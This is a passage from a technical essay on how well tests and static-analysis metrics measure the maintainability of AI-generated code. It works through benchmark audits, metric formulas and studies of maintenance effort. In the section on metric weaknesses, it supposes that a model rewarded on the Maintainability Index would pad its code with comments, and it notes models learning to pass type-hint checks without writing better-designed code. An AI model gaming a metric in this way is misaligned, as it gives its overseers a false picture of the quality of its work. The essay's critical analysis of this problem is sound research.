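def invoice_total(subtotal, discount):
    return subtotal - discount + (0 if subtotal > 50 else 4.50)

def gift_total(subtotal, wrapping):
    return subtotal + wrapping + (0 if subtotal > 50 else 4.50)
```

The three totals are identical for every order, so every test of those totals gives the same result on both versions. If the shop raises the threshold to £60, a developer edits one line in the version with the shared rule but has to find and edit three in the version with the copied rule. If they miss the one in `invoice_total`, a customer with a £55 order will see a £4.50 delivery charge in the basket and free delivery on the invoice. A test of the new threshold would catch this if someone had written one for the invoice as well as the basket. The copied rule can lower a test score only once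 someone asks for the change, which is why some newer benchmarks set a sequence of tasks that build on each other.

The point predates AI-generated code. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a program that builds an index. The program reads lines of text, makes extra versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. For example, "red delivery van" also yields "delivery van red" and "van red delivery".

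One design has a module for each step: input, shifting the words, sorting and output, with a small controller that runs them in order. Parnas thought that most programmers would choose this design. The modules read each other's tables in memory, so several depend on exactly how the program stores the text. In the other design, each module hides one decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module depends on how the program stores the text, and the other modules call its functions to get characters. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

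He then listed five decisions that a programmer might well want to reverse later, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Likely change | One module per step | Information hiding |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
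| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of full copies | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

Both designs work. Parnas noted that they could use the same data and algorithms, and could even turn into the same machine code. He called them "substantially different even if identical in the runnable representation". If the machine code were the same, no test of the finished program could distinguish them.

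Parnas picked the five changes in this comparison himself, and the two designs would be equally good for a project that only ever changed its input format. He considered the information-hiding design easier to understand, but called this a subjective judgment. He also warned that it could run much more slowly if each of its many small function calls had the usual overhead. A benchmark with a tight time limit might therefore fail the design that is easier to change.

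### Wrong code that passes

A more familiar complaint about execution tests is that they accept wrong answers, which better tests can fix. HumanEval has only a few tests per task, so many inputs go untried. In 2023, the EvalPlus project expanded it into HumanEval+, raising the average from 7.7 tests per task to 774.8, according to Paul and colleagues.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) did something similar for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-ABS*. They first had a language model write tests for lines near the fix that the original tests never ran. They then had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. The 30 top-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The leading agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8%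 to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

One task concerns Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The issue asks for a different way of passing a database password to another program, which accepts it only as text. The original test used only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed this test but would fail if someone stored the password as a number.

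The one-in-five figure depends on the new tests being correct. Three language models voted on whether each deliberately altered patch was really wrong, and an overly strict new test would reject good patches as well as bad ones. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening any new test that was tied to the details of the original fix. Even if the true figure is somewhat lower, some patches that pass SWE-bench Verified are incorrect.

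None of this work addresses design. Both versions of the online shop's pricing code would pass even a perfect set of tests, one that accepts every correct program and rejects every wrong one. Using a hundred times as many tests makes pass@k a better measure of functional correctness, but it does not help distinguish code that shares a rule from code that copies it.

### Correct code that fails

Some tests do depend on the code's structure, usually by accident. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for the tool's diagrams to use type hints, which are notes in the code about the kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed it wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The name isn't in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import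 error.

A test that calls `delivery_charge` directly checks whether the code matches one developer's choice of name, which is closer to what BLEU does than to a measure of maintainability. It could be seen as a crude check on design, because code with the shared pricing rule would pass and code with the copied rule would fail. But code with a shared function called `shipping_fee`, which is just as good, would also fail. A program that defined `delivery_charge`, never used it, and copied the rule three times would pass.

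OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct patch need not share. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description never requested. For example, one original pull request fixed three separate issues in a mathematics library, but the task described only one. OpenAI treats both kinds of test as a flaw in the benchmark. The audited tasks were the hardest for a strong model, so the rates for the whole benchmark should be lower.

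*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimated how many tasks in the whole benchmark have tests that would reject a correct fix. Two language models received each task's description and tests, but not the original fix, and predicted whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The method flagged a task only if both models predicted that some correct fix would fail. On tasks that had been sorted into good and bad using earlier evidence, it caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes in several languages. One flagged task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone submits an enormous year, but its test passes only if the field returns exactly "0-0-0".

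Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the strict tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of these are probably wrong patches that the looser tests accepted, because 29% of failed patches also passed when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were faulty, based on a manual check of 40 tasks that the five leading agents had all failed. That check would have missed strict tests that some agents happen to satisfy.

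OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check too little. The company withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. Overly strict tests lower the resolve rate and weak tests raise it, so the size of the overall error is hard to know. Fixing one fault can also worsen the other, since each detail a new test requires could cause it to reject a good patch.

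OpenAI's stated ideal is a test that doesn't depend on unimportant implementation details and can't be passed with shortcuts. That is the right aim for measuring functional correctness, but the closer benchmark builders get to it, the less their tests will show about the structure of the code.

Strict tests affect training as well as evaluation, because developers use the same kind of hidden tests to reward models. According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 55% of the tasks examined in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, have a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on a corrected set scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks.

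### Whether better test scores go with better code

Test scores could still be a useful guide to maintainability if badly organized code also tends to be wrong, which is plausible. A model that writes the delivery rule three times has three chances to get it wrong. Awkward dependencies alone can also make code fail. For example, the HumanEval sandbox blocks most network connections, so a function that looked up prices from a live service would not pass.

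There is some evidence that test results and maintainability are linked across models. Kadam evaluated thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, though not more efficient code. Someone choosing between a weak model and a strong one may therefore get more maintainable code by picking the one with better test results.

*PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models and found that neither size nor functional correctness predicted which had the best maintainability scores. When two or more models solved the same task, their correct answers still differed substantially on those scores. The comparison relies on static analysis measures, including the Maintainability Index, and such measures can be misleading.

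### Training on test results

Many developers now train coding models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and adjusts it to increase that reward. If the reward is the share of tests passed, it does not directly favor either tidy or untidy code. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of such a reward in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained three small models on programming problems, basing the reward on tests alone in one version and on both tests and automatic checks in another. The checks used MyPy, a static analysis tool that mainly looks for missing or inconsistent type hints. The researchers then evaluated the models on 519 new problems.

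| Model size (parameters) | Training reward | Passed all tests | Passed MyPy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | None (original model) | 19.7% | 21.8% |
| 0.5 billion | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% |
| 0.5 billion | Tests and checks | 30.6% | 95.6% |
| 3 billion | None (original model) | 49.9% | 14.1% |
| 3 billion | Tests only | 56.1% | 14.6% |
| 3 billion | Tests and checks | 55.5% | 92.7% |
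| 7 billion | None (original model) | 59.0% | 15.8% |
| 7 billion | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% |
| 7 billion | Tests and checks | 66.7% | 92.3% |

Training on tests alone raised the correctness of all three models by five to eight points. On the checks, the smallest model got worse by 4.4 points, while the two larger models changed by less than one point, or three or four problems out of 519. These results show no sign that test rewards badly damage the code, but the rewards didn't improve it in this respect either.

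The two trained versions of the largest model passed exactly the same share of tests, but one passed 15% of the type-hint checks and the other 92%, a difference that their test scores did not show. The 92% is weaker evidence of maintainability because that version had trained on the same checks that the researchers used to grade it. Type hints are also a small part of what makes code easy to change, and code with perfect type hints can still repeat the same pricing rule in three places.

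People can sometimes see the difference too. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, trained small models with and without a reward for code quality, calculated from several analysis tools. Reviewers then compared pairs of answers from the two versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, without knowing which was which, and judged the quality-trained version's code better in 78.6% of 159 comparisons. That version also scored higher on the tests (0.690 against 0.567), so some of the preference may have been for code that worked. Llama 3.2 3B would have allowed a cleaner comparison because its two versions had almost equal test scores (0.609 and 0.601), but the published reviews cover only Qwen's code.

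## How static-analysis measures work and where they mislead

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it needs neither tests nor a reference solution and can process thousands of programs quickly. It can also distinguish two programs that behave alike, which tests cannot do. Most static measures are counts.

The function below adds up the delivery charges for an order. A parcel costs £4, or £9 if it weighs more than 20 kilograms, and members pay £6 for a heavy one.

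```python
def delivery_total(weights, member):
    total = 0
    for weight in weights:
        charge = 4
        if weight > 20:
            charge = 9
            if member:
                charge = 6
        total = total + charge
    return total
```

### Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976 to find code that would be hard to test or maintain. The measure is the number of decisions in a function plus one. The example has three decisions, the `for` and the two `if`s, so it scores 4. *Introduction to Code Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Python analysis tool Radon, lists other decisions, including each `elif`, each `except`, and each `and` or `or` in a condition. An `else` adds nothing because the matching `if` already counts. Radon grades functions from A (1 to 5) to F (above 40), so the example gets an A.

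In *Cognitive Complexity*, written for SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, Campbell (2021) accepts that cyclomatic complexity is useful for testing because it gives the minimum number of test cases needed to cover a function fully. She argues, however, that it is a poor guide to how hard a function is to understand. She compares two Java functions that both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One adds up prime numbers using nested loops, with a condition inside the inner loop and a jump back to the outer one. The other uses a switch statement to turn 1, 2 and 3 into "one", "a couple" and "a few". Few readers would find them equally easy to follow.

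Campbell's alternative, cognitive complexity, adds a point for each structure that interrupts reading from top to bottom, plus another point for each level of nesting around that structure. In the delivery example, the `for` adds 1, the first `if` adds 2 because it sits inside the loop, and the second `if` adds 3, for a total of 6. If the three stood one after another, the total would be 3, while the cyclomatic complexity would still be 4. An `else` adds only one point however deep it is, and so does a list of cases. The prime-number function scores 7, and the function that names numbers scores 1.

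Campbell openly chose these rules to match programmers' intuitions. That is a reasonable way to design a measure, but it means only experiments can show whether the scores reflect how difficult people find the code.

### Halstead volume and the Maintainability Index

Maurice Halstead's volume, from 1977, measures the amount of code by counting symbols instead of lines:

V = N × log₂ η

N is the total number of operators (symbols such as `+`) and operands (the values they act on) in a program, and η is the number of distinct ones. Picking one symbol out of the program's vocabulary takes log₂ η bits, so the Halstead volume, V = N log₂ η, is roughly the length of the code in bits.

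Tools differ in what they count as an operator. Radon counts only arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. In the example, it counts the two operators and four operands in `weight > 20` and `total + charge`. All six are different, so N and η are both 6, and V is 6 × log₂ 6, or 15.5. Also counting assignments and keywords such as `if` and `return`, with all the names and numbers that go with them, gives an N of 32, an η of 18 and a V of 133.

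The Maintainability Index combines volume with other counts. According to Arie van Deursen's *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (2014), Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister introduced it in 1992, and Microsoft has included a version in its Visual Studio programming software since 2007. Van Deursen, a software engineering researcher, considers it problematic despite that success. There are several formulas in circulation. Radon's is:

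MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) ÷ 171

Negative results become zero. G is the total cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians as if it were an angle in degrees. The documentation's introduction defines L as source lines, but the Radon function that prepares the inputs uses logical lines, meaning statements. The example has ten source lines and ten logical lines.

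| Term | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 171.0 |
| Volume | 5.2 × ln 15.5 | −14.3 |
| Complexity | 0.23 × 4 | −0.9 |
| Lines | 16.2 × ln 10 | −37.3 |
| Comments | none | 0.0 |
| Total | | 118.5 |
| Index | 100 × 118.5 ÷ 171 | 69.3 |

With the larger Halstead volume of 133, the index would be 62.8.

If nothing else changes, ten extra decisions lower the index by only 1.3 points, and doubling the number of lines lowers it by 6.6. A single comment line above the function makes C 10% and adds about 18 points, which raises the example from 69 to about 87. The comment's content doesn't matter, so `# this is a function` would have the same effect. The comment term keeps growing until there are about 59 comment lines for every 100 source lines, where it adds 29 points.

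The choice of names doesn't affect these measures. If someone replaces each name, such as `weight` or `charge`, with its own single letter, the number of different names stays the same, and so do the cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and maintainability index.

### An index gap made of comments

The comment term matters because researchers use Radon's index to compare models. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran three static analysis tools on 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. The figures below are averages for two of the models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, over programs that passed all tests on tasks labelled Easy.

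| Average per program | o3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 5.94 | 6.10 |
| Source lines | 12.29 | 12.79 |
| Logical lines | 12.70 | 12.90 |
| Comment lines | 3.59 | 0.02 |
| Maintainability Index | 82.12 | 64.93 |

The programs are almost equally long and complex, yet their scores differ by 17.2 points. According to Radon's formula, the differences in average complexity and logical lines account for only 0.2 of those points. Huang and colleagues don't report Halstead volume, but it can't explain the rest, because DeepSeek's programs would need about 270 times the volume of o3's, which is impossible for programs of nearly the same length.

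Comments are the remaining factor. o3 wrote 29.22 comment lines per 100 source lines, which adds 26.1 points in the formula, and DeepSeek wrote 0.12, which adds 2.1. The difference is 24 points, more than the whole gap. This is an overestimate because it applies the formula to averages. The first few comments in a program add far more points than later ones, so a model that comments some programs heavily and others not at all gets a smaller average bonus than its average comment rate suggests. Even so, comments account for practically all of the gap, and o3's programs would score about 65 without them.

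Comments can make code easier to maintain, and DeepSeek's near-total lack of them might be a weakness in a long-lived project. But the index rises with the number of comment lines, whatever they contain. By default, the Radon function also counts multi-line strings as comments because they usually document a function, though the Radon documentation warns that this is not always safe. Someone who saw only the scores of 82 and 65 would probably conclude that o3 had organized its code better, but the other figures don't support that.

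Radon's makers don't encourage such fine comparisons. Radon's *Command-line Usage* ranks every maintainability index score of 20 or more as "very high", so both models get the top grade. The documentation also calls the index "a very experimental metric" that deserves less weight than the tool's other measures.

### Duplication, coding rules and technical debt

None of the four measures above checks for copied code. Duplication detectors find it by searching a project for long runs of identical tokens. According to SonarSource's *Understanding measures and metrics*, SonarQube counts a block in most languages as duplicated if at least 100 successive tokens, spread over at least ten lines, also appear elsewhere. In Java the threshold is ten successive statements. SonarQube ignores differences in indentation and string literals.

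High thresholds prevent false alarms, since short stretches of code often look alike by coincidence, but they also miss a lot of real duplication. The `delivery_total` function has only 40 tokens, so a developer could paste it into a second file and SonarQube would report no duplication. The free-delivery rule repeated three times in the earlier shop example, `0 if subtotal > 50 else 4.50`, has only seven tokens. Copying that rule even improves the Maintainability Index. By Radon's method, the index is about 69 with three copies and about 67 with one shared function, mainly because the shared function adds two lines. The complexity measures do better, since total cognitive complexity is 3 with the copies and 1 with the shared function.

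Rule checkers search code for patterns that their makers consider bad practice. Pylint, one of the most widely used for Python, sorts its findings into conventions (style), refactoring suggestions (signs of unnecessarily complicated structure), warnings (questionable usage) and errors (definite mistakes). With default settings, it reports two convention issues in the delivery example, because neither the file nor the function begins with a description. Such findings are specific enough for a developer to act on, but adding them up is harder to justify, because a missing description and a forty-branch function may each count as one issue.

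SonarQube has its own rules and calls violations that affect maintainability "code smells". Examples are an unused variable and a function whose cognitive complexity is over a set limit. Each rule has an estimate of how many minutes it takes to fix a violation, and SonarQube adds up the estimates for all violations to get a project's technical debt. It then divides the debt by the estimated time to write the code, which is 30 minutes per line unless the user changes it. In SonarSource's example, a project of 63,987 lines has 122,563 minutes of debt, or about 255 eight-hour days. That is 6.4% of the estimated time to write it, which gives it a B rating. Ratings range from A, for up to 5%, to E, for 50% or more.

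SonarQube's estimate covers the work of removing the smells. It leaves out the extra work that future changes will take if nobody removes them, which is what technical debt usually means. A tangled function that nobody will open again takes work to fix but causes no extra work later, while a small flaw in code that developers edit every week may cause a lot.

Dividing by length also rewards long-winded code. If a model took twice as many lines to do the same job, with the same number of smells, the project's ratio would fall from 6.4% to 3.2% and its rating would rise from B to A.

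### Length, conventions and design across files

Without that division, longer code scores worse because it contains more of everything being counted. A file of ten functions like `delivery_total` has a Maintainability Index of about 35, half the score of a file with one, although each function is just as easy to follow. Splitting it into ten files would raise each score to 69. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that several models' programs had more Pylint issues on harder tasks but fewer per line.

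So code size affects both total counts and counts per line. A two-line function with no decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, or 0.5 per line, which is worse than the delivery example's 0.4. *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) studied about 730,000 Java methods from 47 open-source projects and found that dividing a measure by size often left it correlated with size, positively for some measures and negatively for others.

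Projects also have different conventions. Pylint's warning about missing docstrings is useful in a library that strangers will use, but pointless in a project that documents its functions elsewhere. A generated patch that added docstrings to every function in such a project would get a better score and annoy the maintainers. Comparisons between languages are even less reliable. According to SonarSource, SonarQube's JavaScript analyzer adds a point of cyclomatic complexity for each `throw` statement and its Java analyzer does not, so the same logic can get different scores in the two languages.

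The most important gap in these measures is that they can miss poor design that spans several functions or files. Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity describe one function at a time, and Radon calculates the maintainability index one file at a time. The weaker of Parnas's two indexing designs was hard to change because its modules all relied on the same details of how the program stored its text, and a function that relies on such details can still be short, flat and well commented. Some analyzers catch part of this problem by counting the links between classes. But they can't predict which changes a project will need, and a link adds work only when a change to one class requires a change to the other.

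These weaknesses matter more when someone is trying to improve the score. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, expected developers to work on whatever SonarSource measured, and designed the rules so that the easiest way to improve the score would also be good practice. For example, cognitive complexity adds nothing for a function call, which encourages developers to break up long functions. Moving the two `if`s of the delivery example into a separate function reduces the total from 6 to 4, whether the new function is called `charge_for_parcel` or `part_two`. The index's comment term is much easier to exploit. Rewarding a model for its Radon score during training would probably produce a lot of comments before any better structure. The models that Yao's group rewarded for passing type-hint checks likewise learned to pass them, without necessarily writing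 better-designed code.

### How well the measures predict human effort

A crude measure could still be useful if code with bad scores usually takes people longer to understand or change. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people to read code, studying the history of real projects, and timing developers at work.

Chuniversiteit's *An empirical validation of cognitive complexity* concludes that cognitive complexity works reasonably well, unlike earlier measures. It summarizes a study that pooled about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code from earlier experiments. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder to understand, but the results were mixed on whether they also made more mistakes about what the code did. Understanding a short extract is only the first part of most maintenance work, though, and nobody in the experiments had to change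 a system.

Project histories contain much more data, but they are a weaker measure of effort. *Do Internal Software Metrics Have Relationship with Fault-proneness and Change-proneness?* (2023) compared 25 measures of size, coupling, inheritance and other aspects of design with the histories of 22 open-source Java systems. Many were significantly related to how often developers changed the code, but most had only a low to moderate correlation with faults.

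Frequent changes are a doubtful sign of poor maintainability. Developers may change a class often because it is badly written, or because it does what users care about most. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* points out that a class may be both smelly and frequently changed just because it has a central role, and that maintenance can itself introduce smells. Chowdhury's group, who also used frequency of change to indicate effort, concluded that researchers should stop looking for one general model of maintainability. In their data, the usefulness of a measure depended on method size and on how researchers defined maintenance effort, which is also why earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions.

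Few studies have timed maintenance directly. The most thorough is probably *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues. Different companies had built four web-based information systems in Java to the same requirements, and after two years of use all four needed changes to run on a new platform. The researchers hired six professional developers, who each adapted one system to the platform in two tasks, added a feature in a third, and then repeated all three tasks on a second system. This took each developer three to four weeks. A plug-in for their code editor recorded how long they spent on each file, and together they modified 298 of the 379 files.

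The researchers then checked whether files with more code smells had taken longer. They looked at 12 smells, including God Class, a class that does too much, and Shotgun Surgery, where one change requires small edits in many classes. Their analysis adjusted for the developer, the system, whether it was the developer's first or second round, the size of the file and the number of changes made to it. After those adjustments, none of the 12 smells was significantly associated with more effort, and Refused Bequest, where a class inherits features it doesn't use, was associated with less. File size and the number of changes accounted for almost all of the variation that the analysis could explain.

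Files with code smells were worse to work on in one sense: they tended to be long, with about twice as many lines on average as smell-free files, though a line count would have been enough to find this. Sjøberg and colleagues concluded that reducing the amount of code and adopting work practices that limit the number of changes may do more good than removing smells.

Adjusting for file size and number of changes may hide some of the harm that smells do. If a God Class is hard to work with because it is big, adjusting for size removes the effect the researchers were looking for. They used the number of changes as a sign of how well a developer had done the task, but if bad structure causes false starts, the harm will show up as extra changes and not as a smell effect. Measuring one file at a time is also a poor way to detect the harm of Shotgun Surgery, which makes extra work in other files.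 The study had only six developers. It is good evidence that smell counts add little to a count of lines, but weaker evidence that smells are harmless.

The four systems also show how measures per line can mislead. All four met the same requirements, but the smallest had 4,983 lines of Java and the largest 26,679. The largest contained the most smells, 161 against 44 in the smallest, yet it had the fewest per thousand lines, about 6 against 8.8, so it was the cleanest of the four by smell density. Later work on the same systems found that smell density identified the least maintainable of the three smaller ones but was unreliable when the systems differed a lot in size.

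*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) had used the same tasks to test the Maintainability Index, structural measures, two smells and size on whole systems. The measures disagreed about which systems were most maintainable. Only size and low cohesion, meaning classes whose parts have little to do with each other, were strongly associated with more effort. Four systems are too few to settle much, but the index failed to predict effort in the kind of comparison people use it for.

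Sjøberg and colleagues reviewed 13 other studies of smells, only two of which recorded the time people spent, and found contradictory results on several smells. In one study, developers needed to make matching edits to only 36% of duplicated code. In another, at least half of the methods containing duplicates took more effort to change. A third found that duplicates in Java and C# code contained more faults than average when developers had changed them inconsistently. The copied delivery rule carries the same risk. Abbes and others tested 24 students and professionals and found that a God Class or an overlong method alone did not slow them down, but the two together did, and also led to more wrong answers. A smell count that adds up problems separately would miss that interaction.

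One explanation for the weak results is that total time is too coarse a measure. *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?* (2016) suggests looking separately at reading, editing, searching and navigating, since a smell might slow down one and not another. Its effect would then depend on how much of each activity a task involves.

*Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a review of 38 studies, mostly from 2010 to 2025, suggests that the findings have changed little. Design-level smells were linked to faults more consistently than smells within single methods, and models that included a smell's severity usually predicted faults better than models that recorded only its presence. The effect of smells on directly measured effort was still inconsistent after researchers controlled for other factors.

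All of these studies involved human maintainers. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents failed more often when building on other agents' work, and that the complexity, Halstead volume and length of the code they inherited did not explain why.

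## Static analysis of generated code that passes its tests

Static measures are crude, but they can help show how much a pass rate leaves out. Static scores vary a great deal among passing solutions from different models, though some of the variation comes from code length, comments and the analysis tools.

### Correct solutions from 73 models

Huang and colleagues analysed 65,663 programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short competitive programming problems labelled Easy, Medium or Hard. The 73 models had each answered up to 1,055 problems ten times, and the researchers kept the first answer to each problem. They ran Pylint, Radon and SonarQube on every program, then repeated the analysis on only the programs that passed their tests. The second analysis matters because a failing program may look short and simple only because it is incomplete.

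They also calculated findings per 100 source lines, dividing each group's total findings by its total number of lines.

The detailed results cover ten models, the most correct one from each organisation, all released by mid-2025. The table shows six of them, with figures averaged over each model's correct solutions to Hard tasks.

| Model | Source lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Pylint findings per program | Pylint findings per 100 lines | SonarQube maintainability issues per 100 lines |
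|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.3 | 7.10 | 12.36 | 45.31 | 3.13 |
| o3 | 35.9 | 13.45 | 9.71 | 27.04 | 5.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42.1 | 15.50 | 13.40 | 31.84 | 4.40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.1 | 14.50 | 13.87 | 33.78 | 5.80 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 7.23 | 10.23 | 31.67 | 8.57 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.7 | 18.06 | 59.42 | 127.28 | 4.68 |

All of these programs count as equally good under pass@k, but Claude Opus 4's are about a third shorter than DeepSeek-R1-0528's and have less than half the complexity. Claude's programs also have a higher Maintainability Index (75.96 against 40.70), although DeepSeek's near-total lack of comments could account for up to 23 points of the 35-point gap.

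The complexity gap is probably smaller than it looks. On Easy tasks, Claude's average complexity is 8.16 over all its programs and 3.54 over the correct ones, while its other averages hardly change, so the researchers probably calculated complexity differently for the two averages. The mismatch is largest for the models that write the fewest functions. This may be because Radon's complexity scores apply to functions and classes, and the researchers counted a plain script as zero in one analysis and left it out of the other. Over all Hard programs, correct or not, Claude averages 13.05 and DeepSeek 20.56.

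Which model's code looks cleanest also depends on the tool. Of the ten models, o3 has the fewest Pylint findings per 100 lines but the second most SonarQube maintainability issues, and the reverse is true of Claude. Most of Claude's Pylint findings (10.58 of 12.36 per program) concern conventions such as naming and missing descriptions.

Qwen3's correct programs have more Pylint findings on Hard tasks than on Easy ones, but fewer per line. The average rises from 5.19 to 13.87 per program and falls from 45.68 to 33.78 per 100 lines. The Hard solutions are almost four times as long, and some findings don't increase with length. For example, a missing file description counts once per program, which adds about nine findings per 100 lines to an 11-line program and about two to a 41-line program. SonarQube's rate changes little, from 5.55 to 5.80 issues per 100 lines.

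Length doesn't explain every difference. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averages about 95 Pylint warnings per 100 lines on Hard tasks, while the other nine models average between 0.5 and 7.1. A team that relies on Pylint couldn't learn this from the model's pass rate.

Even after normalising, the averages cover different problems, because each includes only the Hard tasks that its model solved. A weaker model's few successes are probably on the easier problems, which need less code, so the comparison may make Mistral Large look better than it is.

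### Whether stronger models write cleaner code

Some of Huang's results support the idea that correctness and maintainability go together. Across the whole collection, passing programs had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than failing ones, even though they were longer.

The pattern is less clear among the ten leading models. For nine of them, the average index on Hard tasks is lower over correct programs than over all programs, so their failing programs scored higher on average. o3, for example, averages 60.50 over its correct programs and 71.18 over all its programs. A correct solution to a hard problem often has to be long, and the index penalises length. SonarQube, however, mostly reports slightly fewer issues in the correct programs.

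Comparisons between models are similarly mixed. On LiveCodeBench, the models that solved more problems generally wrote longer, more complex code, with more convention issues and refactoring suggestions but fewer outright errors. When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with the 29 models they could still run, the stronger models tended to have fewer Pylint findings, a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube issues. The results may differ because HumanEval tasks need only a few lines, so solving more of them doesn't require much longer code.

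A pass rate is some guide to static quality when the tasks are easy and the models differ a lot in ability, but a poor guide to which of several strong models writes the simplest solution to a hard problem.

### Choosing between models that both pass

*PreMaQ* looks at this choice task by task, using 2,695 tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP+, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. The researchers ran four models on their own machines: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Phi-4, which date from 2023 and 2024, and Qwen3.5 27B, from 2026.

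They scored the code with two indicators. The Code Smell Score starts at 10 and subtracts points for Pylint findings in proportion to the number of statements:

CSS = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactoring suggestions + convention issues) ÷ statements

Negative results become zero. The other indicator is the Maintainability Index without its comment term.

The Code Smell Score penalizes short programs more than long ones for the same issues. The `delivery_total` function has ten statements and two convention issues, both for missing descriptions, so it scores 8. The two-line `total_price` that calls `sum` has the same two issues but only two statements, so it scores 0.

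| Model | Average share of tests passed | Code Smell Score, passing code | Maintainability Index, passing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 52.5% | 4.21 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 63.7% | 3.27 | 76.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 64.2% | 3.87 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0% | 3.87 | 66.2 |

Code from models that pass more tests has a lower Maintainability Index, while the Code Smell Score shows no clear trend. The index is lower partly because the strongest model solves harder problems, whose solutions are longer. On HumanEval+, where every model passes at least 83% of the tests on average, the order is the same but the gap between the top and bottom models shrinks from 12 points to under 6.

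On HumanEval+, the models' ranking also depends heavily on the indicator. Qwen3.5 has the best Code Smell Score, 5.99 against about 4 for each of the others, but the worst Maintainability Index.

For 56.9% of the tasks, at least two models produced a correct answer. On those tasks, the best and worst correct answers differed by an average of 2.83 points on the Code Smell Score and 8.49 on the index. A passing answer picked at random can therefore score a fair amount worse than the best one on these measures. In one BigCodeBench task, three models wrote date-handling code that passed every test, but one answer contained a branch that could never run. The next developer would have to read that branch and work out that it does nothing.

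No single model was reliably the best choice either. The researchers combined the two indicators into one score and measured how much of the gap between a random choice and the best possible choice each strategy closed. Always using the model with the best average closed 17.2% of it. Their method, which predicts the score for each task from a model's internal activity while it reads the prompt, closed 59.5%. A similar predictor that used only the prompt's text closed 49.6%, so which model will score best depends in large part on the task.

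### Patches that all three models got right

Patching an existing project is closer to everyday maintenance than solving a puzzle is. Sun and colleagues used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, to run three models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) resolved 36% of them, DeepSeek-Reasoner 20% and GPT-4o (2024) 16%. The three models resolved 17 tasks in common, and the researchers scanned the patched repositories for those tasks with 39 maintainability rules from CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool.

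The human patches introduced 30 findings. Each model's patches introduced 414 to 423, plus two warnings. Of each model's findings, 360 to 365 were circular imports, where two files each need the other to load. Sun and colleagues concluded that the generated code passes tests but risks adding technical debt, and that the models add imports without accounting for how the project's files depend on one another.

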